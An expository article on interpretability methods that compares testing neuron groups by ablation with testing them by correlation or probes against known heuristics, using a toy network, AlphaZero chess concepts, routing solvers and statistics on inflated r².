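# Testing groups of neurons by ablation and by correlation with known heuristics

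## Neuron groups, known heuristics and the two tests

A neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units called neurons. Training on examples, rather than a programmer's rules, determines what they do. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network arrives at its outputs, often by looking for groups of neurons that work together on one task, such as recognising a plural noun or carrying out part of an addition. They can check whether they have found such a group by comparing its activity with a rule that people already know, or by disabling the group and measuring how much worse the network performs. These two checks can disagree, so it matters exactly what each one measures.

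### Units, heuristics and data

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from earlier layers by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after applying a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero. The number that a neuron or other component produces for a particular input is its activation. A unit is any single component whose activation a researcher can read and change. It may be a neuron, a channel in a convolutional network (a small filter that slides over an image and responds to one pattern), or an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to the current one). A neuron group is a set of units that a discovery method proposes as working together.

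A heuristic is a simple rule, known to people, that gives the right answer on many inputs and can be written as a feature of the input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example from networks trained to judge whether a string of brackets balances. Every balanced string starts with an opening bracket, so the rule "say yes if the first symbol is an opening bracket" correctly labels all the balanced strings and half of the unbalanced ones. Balance is the core feature, which defines the correct answer, while the first symbol is a shortcut feature, which only correlates with the correct answer in the training data.

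In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) sorted a language model's neurons by the arithmetic heuristic each one seemed to follow. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same method. It takes the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and measures how consistently they share a pattern, such as a number in the sum lying within a certain range or the result leaving a certain remainder on division. A neuron counts as matching a heuristic if its score is at least 0.6. This threshold is a convention, and a neuron that passes it may still respond to many other things.

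Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if relations that held in training no longer hold. A network can follow different rules on the two kinds of input. Some of the bracket models answer OOD strings as the first-symbol rule predicts, but they cannot be following that rule in distribution, because their accuracy there is higher than the rule could produce. The paper hypothesizes that a mechanism from early training remains in the finished network, which suppresses it only on in-distribution inputs.

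The correlation r measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is the average product of the two quantities after each has been shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have standard deviation one. Alignment is the statistical association, measured by r or a related measure, between the activations of a unit or group and a known feature. Researchers also report r², the share of variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. Squaring removes the sign and never increases the magnitude, but a unit can still have a high r² with one feature merely because it tracks another feature that is correlated with the first.

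Ablation replaces a group's activations with values that carry no information about the current input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that these values are usually zero or the average activation over the training distribution. The resulting change in the network's behaviour is the group's causal importance. A raw loss of accuracy means little by itself, since removing almost any twenty units may do some harm. The excess drop is therefore the accuracy lost by ablating the group minus the average loss from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layer. If ablating the group lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and ablating random groups lowers it by 3 on average, the excess drop is 9 points.

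### How researchers find groups

A method for discovering groups of neurons needs a measure of how closely two neurons are related. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph with a node for each neuron. In one version, the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons, so this version requires no data. Another version uses the squared rank correlation between the two neurons' activations over a set of images, which can link neurons in distant layers. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups, with strong edges within groups and weak edges between them. Both versions ignore sign, so two neurons count as equally close whether one excites or suppresses the other.

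Neurons may also belong together because the same predictions depend on them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million short texts through the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each text, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next word by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the word's log-probability changes with that activation. They kept the top five neurons per layer, linked pairs that appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and split the resulting graph into communities. One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together promote words starting with a vowel after "an".

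In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) group sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and it can serve as a unit because researchers can read and change it. Deng and colleagues take the most active features for a single prompt and link two in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the words of the prompt. They discard features that fire on more than 1% of words in a large corpus, as too general to interpret, and treat each connected set of the remaining features as a group. A question about the capital of China yields one group for China and another for capital cities.

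*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons in image classifiers. The method starts from a target neuron and the 50 image patches that activate it most. It then searches the preceding layer for the few neurons whose removal would most change that set of patches, using a gradient-based score because trying every combination would take too long. Finally, it clusters those neurons by the visual features they share. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can therefore belong to two groups, which would be impossible in a strict partition of the network.

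Factorisation does without a graph. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the activations of one layer as a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word of text, and look for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ ZY.

Each of the k columns of Z is a weighted combination of neurons. Y, which has no negative entries, records how much each combination contributes to each word. To limit the number of neurons in each combination, the method keeps only the few largest entries in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Independent component analysis, which *FNF* (2026) borrows from brain imaging, also treats the observed activity as a mixture and tries to separate it into statistically independent sources.

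### Why each group needs a test

In a factorisation the researcher chooses k, and Shafran and colleagues tried values from 100 to 400. If k is 100, the procedure returns 100 recipes regardless of what the network has learned. Hod and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at 16 for small networks and 32 for large ones, and the same algorithm would divide an untrained network into 16 clusters too. Statisticians have long known about this problem, which *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* describes as "cluster tendency", meaning that clustering algorithms tend to divide data even when it has no natural clusters.

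Groups that look meaningful are only partial evidence that a method has found something the model learned. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, though most were simple ones that fire on a single word. Features can also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of a large autoencoder and found that just 30% of its features recurred.

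A method with a strict enough threshold can find nothing. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search that found no coherent features among 200 candidates in each of two untrained models, and a single incoherent one in a third. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found that trained networks usually split into tightly connected groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones do. The results of a search can therefore provide some evidence of learned structure, but they don't show that any particular group has a function.

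Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, lists possible explanations for a cluster of attention heads that fire together: the heads may jointly carry out a function, respond to a common input while contributing little to the output, or all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels. The clustering looks the same in every case. In the language model OLMoE, Xu found a pattern of co-activation about three standard deviations above what random divisions of the data produced. Yet ablating a cluster of 22 heads within that pattern improved the model's predictions, and by more than ablating random heads did. Xu tested only this one candidate against five random sets, and concedes that it was less tidy than the clusters from other models. The result still shows that a statistically real group may do nothing useful.

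When researchers do test their groups, many turn out to matter little. Deng and colleagues found that two or three groups per prompt typically had a much larger effect than all the others. *ADAG* (2026) reports a similar result for a prompt that a language model completes with "Austin". Ablating most clusters barely affected the answer, but ablating the one labelled "capital city first token" changed it to "Texas". Shilov and colleagues tested thousands of communities and found, for 10.3% of new texts, at least one that accounted for some layer's contribution to the prediction. The figure for random groups was 3%, so chance alone can produce a fair number of apparent successes.

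### Two separate questions

Correlation tests whether a group's activity follows a known heuristic. A good match suggests that the group encodes the feature, meaning that one can read the feature from the group's activations. Ablation tests whether the network depends on the group. If changing the information in the group changes the output, the network uses that information. Hod and colleagues distinguished the two as "coherence" and "importance". Their clusters were important more often than random groups, though not always more important on average.

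A group of neurons can encode a feature that the network never uses. Researchers usually test whether a feature is encoded by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the feature from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two limits of this method. A successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the feature, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and even if it reads the feature itself, later layers may ignore that feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows the second problem in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the positions that represent the objects, but overwriting those positions with activations from another image no longer affected the answer.

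The reverse also happens in the same models. In the middle layers, overwriting the object positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A model may depend on a group that matches no known heuristic because the group does something nobody has described, or because it passes along an intermediate result. The group's description may also be at fault. Deng and colleagues found that no group from their prompts about Spain had "Spain" in its feature descriptions. Yet when they ablated one country's group and amplified another's, the model answered for the wrong country in 96% of cases on average. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that masking a few dozen neurons can badly impair a language model. This shows that the model depends on those neurons, but not what they compute.

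A small effect from ablation is also ambiguous, because other units may be able to do the same job (redundancy). In the "an" community, removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, but removing all six at once changes most predictions.

### A running example

A toy network with nothing hidden makes it possible to say exactly what each test should find. Every input has a correct label, the core feature c, which equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Every input also has a shortcut s, again +1 or −1. In distribution, s agrees with c on 95% of inputs, with the disagreements spread evenly over the two labels. Both features then average zero with a standard deviation of one, so their correlation is simply the average of the product cs:

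0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

Out of distribution s agrees with c on only 50% of inputs, as often as a coin toss would, and the correlation is zero.

The network contains two groups of units. Group C outputs c and group S outputs s, without error, on every input of either kind. The network answers with the sign of

C + bS,

where b is a weight, zero or larger, that training has fixed. It sets how much S counts. With b below 1, C prevails whenever the two groups disagree, and with b above 1, S does. An investigator does not know the value of b or which feature each group outputs, and has only the activations, the network's answers and the freedom to ablate either group.

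## Measuring alignment with known heuristics

In the toy network, an investigator can record each group's output on a thousand inputs and compare it with the core feature c and the shortcut s. In distribution, group S correlates perfectly with s and at 0.9 with c, and group C does the reverse. The comparison identifies both groups, but only because the candidate features include both c and s and neither group responds to anything else. Units in real networks usually respond to several things, so researchers need a measure that fits the claim they want to make.

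### Units from features, features from units

Pearson correlation compares one unit with one feature. If the unit has activations aᵢ and the feature has values fᵢ on n inputs,

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(fᵢ − f̄) / (σₐσ_f),

where ā and f̄ are the means and σₐ and σ_f the standard deviations. The measure picks up only straight-line relationships. A unit that fires for numbers near 50, out of a range from 0 to 100, has a correlation of about zero with the number itself. It correlates strongly with the yes/no feature "near 50", so the result depends on how the investigator writes the heuristic down.

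To compare a unit with several features at once, researchers fit a regression

a ≈ β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ,

choosing the weights β that make the squared errors as small as possible. R² is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the total squared deviation of a from its mean. A high R² supports the claim that the listed features, taken together, describe most of what the unit does.

A probe runs the regression the other way, predicting one feature from all the units in a group:

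f ≈ w₀ + w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ.

A high R² now means that the feature can be worked out from the group's activations, whatever else the units respond to. With one unit and one feature, the two directions give the same r², but with more they can give very different values. For example, if two uncorrelated features f and g each have a variance of one, and two units output f + 3g and f − 3g, then f accounts for only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of each unit's variance. But the two outputs add up to 2f, so a probe recovers f perfectly. The group therefore encodes f, even though neither unit is mainly an f detector.

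Many heuristics are yes/no concepts, so researchers often set a threshold above which a unit counts as active. Intersection over union (IoU) is then the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why it matters that IoU counts both activations without the concept and instances of the concept without activation. Its example uses six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds only to the three pets. Every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so "animal" and "pet" get the same score if only the activating pictures are counted. Every dog activates the neuron, so "dog" and "pet" get the same score if only pictures containing the concept are counted. The IoU is 1 for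 "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests, one for concepts that are too narrow and one for concepts that are too broad. Only five of the 18 measures they examined, including Pearson correlation and IoU, passed both. Inspecting the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, perhaps the most common method, failed. The matching score for arithmetic neurons also starts from these inputs, so it may have the same weakness.

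### Summarising a group

To compare a group of units with a feature, the investigator first has to summarize the units' activations. The simplest summary is the mean, but it can hide a feature that the units track. Suppose group S in the toy network consists of two units, one that outputs s and one that outputs −s, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The mean is zero on every input, even though both units track the shortcut perfectly. The graph methods of Hod and colleagues could easily produce such a group because they ignore sign.

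Reporting the best single unit avoids the cancellation, but searching for that unit inflates the score. Suppose a group has 100 units, none of them related to the heuristic, and the investigator measures them on 100 inputs. By chance alone, each correlation will typically be about 0.1 away from zero, and the largest of the hundred about 0.27 away. If the investigator tries 50 heuristics instead of one, the largest chance correlation rises to nearly 0.4. Choosing the unit on one set of inputs and scoring it on another removes this inflation. The best unit can still understate what the group encodes. In the example with f and g, neither unit correlates with f above 0.32, although the pair determines f exactly.

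A probe finds the best weighted combination of units, so it detects information even when units encode it with opposite signs or it is spread across them. But the network may never form that combination. If two units compute f + 3g and f − 3g, and the next layer only adds them, the g terms cancel and nothing after that point can depend on g. A probe can still recover g exactly by subtracting one unit from the other. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the argument by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence either way about whether the network uses the information.

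*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares several ways of ranking neurons by their importance for a grammatical attribute of words. A method called Gaussian did well when judged by how much a probe could read from its top neurons, but it did worse than the other methods when judged by how much changing those neurons affected the model. The choice of summary measure can therefore change which neurons an investigator studies, as well as the scores those neurons get.

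### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs an estimate of the game's result and a probability for each move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether human chess ideas could be read from the network's activations. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, including whether a position contains a fork or a pin.

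For each concept, they fitted a linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and, for concepts with continuous values, tested it on another 30,000. Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for an unrestricted probe to fit noise, so they penalised large weights with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They reported R² (written r² in the paper) on the test positions.

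McGrath and colleagues also ran two controls. First, they fitted the same probe to the raw board description. The number of pieces on each side is easy to read from that description, so reading it from a later layer isn't evidence of what the network learned. Second, they gave every position a random number as its "concept" to check that the probe couldn't fit arbitrary targets.

Early in training, a probe halfway through the network could barely predict Stockfish's overall score. The fit began to improve substantially only after 16,000 of the million training steps, and after 64,000 steps its R² was above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results. The number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop was hard to read at any layer. Threats were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder to read in later ones, which suggests that the network uses them as an intermediate result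 and then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe misses.

In 12 of the positions with the probe's most extreme errors, the probe rated White's prospects higher than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula doesn't need to account for the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does. The linear fit had a high R² despite this systematic difference between the network's evaluation and the heuristic.

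McGrath and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No value of R² between zero and one marks the point at which a concept is present. The restriction on the weights can lower the score of a concept that the network spreads over many squares. A probe may read something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, and testing on new positions doesn't reveal this if the two also occur together there. They describe their results as correlation, not causation. Intervening is difficult in chess because concepts are entangled. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts the king in check if the queen was shielding it. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

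They also did the reverse, predicting the network's estimate of the result from the concepts. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the fitted weights settled near the values chess books give each piece. The fitted formula describes the network's output well, but it may not correspond to any step inside the network.

### Distance and planning in routing solvers

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every location once and returns to the start. Some neural networks solve it by choosing one stop after another. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, studied three such solvers, called AM, POMO and LEHD. They took the activations for the current location and for a possible next stop, and fitted a linear probe to predict the distance between them. In a second version they also gave the probe the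 products of corresponding activations. The R² depended heavily on this choice:

| Activations | Without products | With products |
|---|---|---|
| AM, before the first attention layer | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The top row is the baseline, because its activations are only a linear transformation of the locations' coordinates. Distance isn't a linear function of coordinates, so a plain probe fails on this row, but a probe that is also given products of activations can do part of the calculation itself. POMO's 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed distance. Zhang and colleagues include the products because attention layers multiply activations in a similar way. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion about POMO depend on what the probe is allowed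 to do, whereas LEHD scores 0.94 with or without the products.

The task for a second probe was to distinguish the next stop on the optimal tour from the nearest stop, in cases where the two differed. Ranking by distance alone did no better than chance, but the probe ranked the optimal stop higher about 76% to 86% of the time when it used the solvers' later layers. Zhang and colleagues then used the size of the probes' weights to pick out two of the 128 numbers in LEHD's final activations. Setting both to zero increased the solver's average excess over the best tour length from 0.57% to 60.43%. Setting two other prominent numbers to zero increased it only to 0.62%.

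Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, call earlier interpretability work on these solvers "exclusively correlational". That is too strong, given the ablation, though the ablation doesn't show which information in the two numbers mattered. To test for planning, they used a probe that predicted, from the activations for each unvisited location, which one the solver would choose several steps later. For LEHD, the probe was right about 80% of the time two steps ahead, and it remained more accurate than the probes for AM and POMO up to four or five steps ahead.

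To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues found its second-ranked next stop and recorded the route it would take from there. They then returned to the original decision and strengthened the probe's signal for the stops two to five steps along that route, leaving the activations of the two immediate candidates unchanged. LEHD's output shifted towards the second-ranked stop. Equally large changes in random directions did not have this effect, nor did changes to stops further along the route. This is good evidence that the choice of the next stop depends on information about later ones.

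They also replaced the activations for the tour's starting point with those of a location already visited. When this location and the starting point lay in nearly opposite directions from the current location, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order, but POMO's order hardly changed. These experiments changed the representations of future stops and of the start, not the distance information that Zhang and colleagues had read with their probe, so they don't show whether the solvers use that information.

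### What alignment can and cannot establish

The work on LEHD shows alignment at its most useful. A probe needs only recorded activations and the feature's value for each input, so it takes much less computation than rerunning a network with each candidate group removed in turn. McGrath and colleagues were able to automate their probing across every concept, layer and stage of training. Alignment also lets us name a group after a feature, which ablation can't do, and the name implies a prediction. If a group carries information about the stop after next, changing that information should change the route. Askari and colleagues used the probe's weights to set the direction of their intervention.

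Better statistics wouldn't remove two other limits. The first is that a list of heuristics can't contain those nobody has thought of. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own fixed set of concepts. When they broke AlphaZero's activations into 720 components without reference to any concept, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. For routing, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, argue that a complete library of decision rules may be impossible to write, because there are too many rules and too many ways to adjust them. They have a language model write and revise short programs until a weighted mixture of them imitates the solver. Nobody has to list the rules beforehand, but they acknowledge that this method explains the solver's behaviour and not its mechanism.

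Askari and colleagues found one such missing heuristic by tracking the shape of the tours. POMO tends to sweep clockwise around its starting point and AM anticlockwise, and both move repeatedly between the edge and the middle of the map. A probe for distance would not have revealed this pattern.

An incomplete list of heuristics can also lead an investigator to mislabel a group rather than leave it unlabelled. In the toy network, group C correlates with the shortcut at 0.9 in distribution. If the investigator has thought of the shortcut but not the core feature, they will probably label group C a shortcut detector, even though it computes the correct answer.

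The other limit is circularity. Several discovery methods form groups from units whose activations are correlated, and such units are partly bound to agree about any feature that one of them tracks. If one unit has a correlation of r with a feature and ρ with a second unit, the second unit's correlation with the feature can't be lower than

rρ − √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²)).

Deng and colleagues link sparse autoencoder features whose activations correlate above 0.9. If one of a linked pair also correlates at 0.9 with a heuristic on the same inputs, the other must correlate with that heuristic at 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 or more. The second match is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. A fair comparison would use other groups whose members are just as closely correlated, since in a random group one member's match doesn't guarantee that the others will match.

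Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on different data from those used to produce it. This guards against chance matches, but not against correlations that hold throughout the distribution. In the toy network, a method that groups correlated units could easily merge C and S, whose outputs correlate at 0.9. Their average would correlate at 0.97 with both the core feature and the shortcut, and new inputs from the same distribution would give the same figures. Out of distribution, both correlations fall to 0.71, which is the first sign that the group contains two different things.

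## How squared correlation overstates what a unit encodes

Squaring a correlation never makes it larger, so the overstatement comes from how people read the result. An r² of 0.81 is a share of variance, but it can be misread as meaning that 81% of the unit is "about" the feature. In the toy network, group C has an r² of 1 with the core feature c and 0.81 with the shortcut s. These add up to 1.81, so they can't be shares of one whole.

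### Correlated features

Group C outputs c and nothing else, so its match with s comes entirely from the correlation between the two features. When a unit a relates to s only through c, the correlations multiply:

r(a, s) = r(a, c) × r(c, s).

In distribution, this gives a correlation of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and an r² of 0.81. Out of distribution, the second factor is zero, so the r² falls to 0 even though group C still computes the same thing. An r² therefore depends on the dataset as well as the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues point to a real case in the language model BERT, where neurons that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to respond to something completely different on another.

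Partial correlation measures how closely a and s still match after one subtracts from each whatever a straight-line fit on c predicts:

r(a, s | c) = [r(a, s) − r(a, c) r(c, s)] / √[(1 − r(a, c)²)(1 − r(c, s)²)].

For group C, nothing remains after the subtraction, so the formula gives 0/0. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the group's output makes its correlations 0.894 with c and 0.805 with s. The partial correlation with s is then zero, as it should be, because 0.894 × 0.9 = 0.805.

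This works only if the investigator has thought of c and recorded it accurately. Suppose the investigator's labels for c are wrong on a random 5% of inputs. The labels then correlate at 0.9 with c and at 0.81 with s, and the partial correlation between group C and s becomes

(0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81) / √(0.19 × 0.344) = 0.67.

Mislabelling one input in twenty is enough to make a group that only outputs c look as if it also tracks the shortcut.

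Researchers who predict brain recordings from features of speech have a similar problem, because sound, grammar and meaning vary together. Many of them use variance partitioning. For two sets of features A and B, *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) gives the formulas

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B),

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B).

Applied to three possible units in the toy network, in distribution, they give:

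| Unit's output | r² with c | r² with s | Unique to c | Unique to s | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| average of c and s | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| c − s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.90 |

The first row correctly shows that s adds nothing beyond c. But the two features share most of the variance, and partitioning can't assign the shared part to either one. In the second row, s uniquely explains only 5% of the variance, yet its partial correlation with the unit is 1 because s explains all the variance that c doesn't. Partitioning and partial correlation can therefore give very different impressions of the same unit.

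The unit in the third row is active only when the features disagree. Each feature alone accounts for 5% of the unit's variance and the two together account for all of it, so each gets a "unique" 95% and the shared part is negative. Statisticians call this suppression, and *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression probably inflated some of its own estimates of unique variance. *Interpretable Embeddings* sets negative R² values to zero because a negative variance has no sensible interpretation. Setting a negative shared part to zero would hide the clearest sign of suppression.

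*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extends partial correlation to whole sets of features by removing one set from both the other set and the brain responses before fitting. With more than a few sets, variance partitioning "quickly becomes intractable" (*Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, 2022), because each combination of sets needs its own regression and ten sets have 1,023 combinations.

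Building inputs in which the features are independent avoids the problem. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, used 700,000 small images of a white shape on a black background, in which position varies independently of shape. They trained networks on selections where squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, then tested them on images where position and shape were unrelated. A network trained on data where position matched shape about 60% of the time gave slightly more similar activations to test images that shared a position, which shape can't explain because the two were unrelated in the test set. The bias was not visible in the six images that most strongly activated the "square" output.

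Such inputs are much harder to build for ordinary language. Unusual combinations may also change how the network works, as in the bracket models that suppress an early mechanism only on familiar inputs.

Units can inherit a match from one another in the same way. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined a claim that a few neurons signal when a language model is making up an answer. They fitted probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which kept only four to ten of 348,160 neurons on each of three question sets. On biomedical questions, the probe ranked a made-up answer above a correct one 97% of the time. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they refitted the probes on resampled data, the average overlap between selections (shared neurons as a fraction of all those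 selected) was only 0.45 to 0.69. The activations therefore contain information about whether an answer is made up, but the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary.

### Sparse autoencoders that mix features

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, which amounts to maximising R². *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this can favour mixing correlated features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The autoencoder has one entry for each feature but can activate only one at a time. It reproduces feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone, but misses one feature when both occur. The squared error on those inputs is 1, so the average over all inputs is 0.4. If the first entry instead points halfway between the two features, the autoencoder reproduces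 both perfectly when they occur together and has a squared error of 0.5 when feature 1 occurs alone. The average falls to 0.2, so training favours the mixed entry.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders on artificial data with five known features, with an average of two present at a time. One feature correlated at 0.4 with each of the others. An autoencoder that could activate two entries on average recovered all five features. They started another autoencoder from this correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active entries. During training, the entries for the other four features each took on some of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component of that feature, and when it was zero, they took on none.

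An autoencoder limited to five active entries had a squared error of 2.73 on data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so someone choosing between the two by variance explained would reject the correct one.

Having too few entries in total causes similar mixing, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 entries to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured whether the old entries shifted more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. On the model Gemma-2-2b, this happened at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 entries, and was strongest at 4,096 and below. This is good evidence that mixing occurs in practice,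 but it doesn't show how badly mixing affects any particular entry.

Larger autoencoders and a looser limit on active entries reduce the mixing, but too loose a limit also causes mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at around 200 active entries in the models they tested, and note that many published autoencoders use fewer than 100. Their experiments cover only a few layers of two language models. Still, if a group of autoencoder features matches a heuristic, part of that match may come from another feature mixed in with them.

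### A set of features and its members

A unit can have an R² of 1 with a list of features while revealing little about any one of them. If a unit outputs the sum of ten independent features with equal variance, its variance is ten times that of each feature, so its r² with each one is only 0.1, although the R² for all ten together is 1.

Suppose each of the ten features is a yes/no property present on half of the inputs. Someone who sees only the unit's output can guess that the first feature is present when the total is above five and absent when it is below five, tossing a coin when it is exactly five. They will be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the output. Calling the unit a detector for the first feature would therefore be misleading, even though the ten features together fully explain the unit.

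Because these features are independent, their r² values add up to R² and can be read as shares. Reporting them alongside R² solves the problem in this case. Correlated features require variance partitioning, which has the limits already described. Neither approach shows what the other units in the group add, which can be decisive, as it was for the units f + 3g and f − 3g.

### Many predictors

R² also rises when the list contains features unrelated to the unit. After subtracting the mean, a unit's activations on n inputs can vary in n − 1 independent directions. Each feature lets the regression fit one of these directions. If the activations are pure noise, each direction contains on average 1/(n − 1) of the total variance, so p irrelevant features will account for

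p/(n − 1).

Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves this result for normally distributed noise. With 50 irrelevant features and 201 inputs, the expected R² is 50/200 = 0.25. The formula in Soch's *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.04, so an R² of 0.33 would not be surprising. Each of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted probe fitted to 100,000 positions would reach an R² of about 0.16 by fitting noise.

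Adjusted R² subtracts the expected inflation:

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

In the example, the adjusted R² is 1 − 0.75 × 200/150 = 0. The correction is right on average, but an R² that reached 0.33 by chance would still leave an adjusted value of 0.11. The correction also assumes the investigator chose the 50 features in advance.

Held-out R², measured on inputs not used for fitting, is a stricter test. If the 50 irrelevant features are normally distributed, its expected value is about −0.34, because weights fitted to noise do worse on new inputs than predicting the mean. The new inputs must be separate from the fitting inputs, so neighbouring words from one story should not be split between the two. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) therefore holds out whole stories, six or seven at a time. It also compares its chosen features with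 random sets of equal size and with random sets of equal total variance.

As before, new inputs from the same distribution don't remove the inflation due to correlated features.

### The best of many

Picking the best of many features inflates r² just as picking the best of many units does. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive how large the best R² will be when no feature is related to the variable being predicted. If the p candidate features are independent and the sample size n is large, n times the best R² from s features has approximately the same distribution as the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal numbers.

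With 1,000 irrelevant features, the largest squared normal number is typically about 11.5, so the best r² on 200 inputs is about 11.5/200, or a little under 0.06. *Distribution under null hypothesis*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, gives the exact distribution for a single feature, which leads to nearly the same answer. Searching over 1,000 units as well raises the number of pairs to a million and the best r² to about 0.12. By the approximation of Fan and colleagues, the best five features together would reach an r² of about 0.23 for a single unit.

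Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics. Using data from 90 people, they predicted the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method kept 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They argue that this figure should be compared with the correlation that the best 25 of 47,292 irrelevant measurements would give, rather than with zero. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) adds that a correlation of 0.92 may not be noteworthy in such a search.

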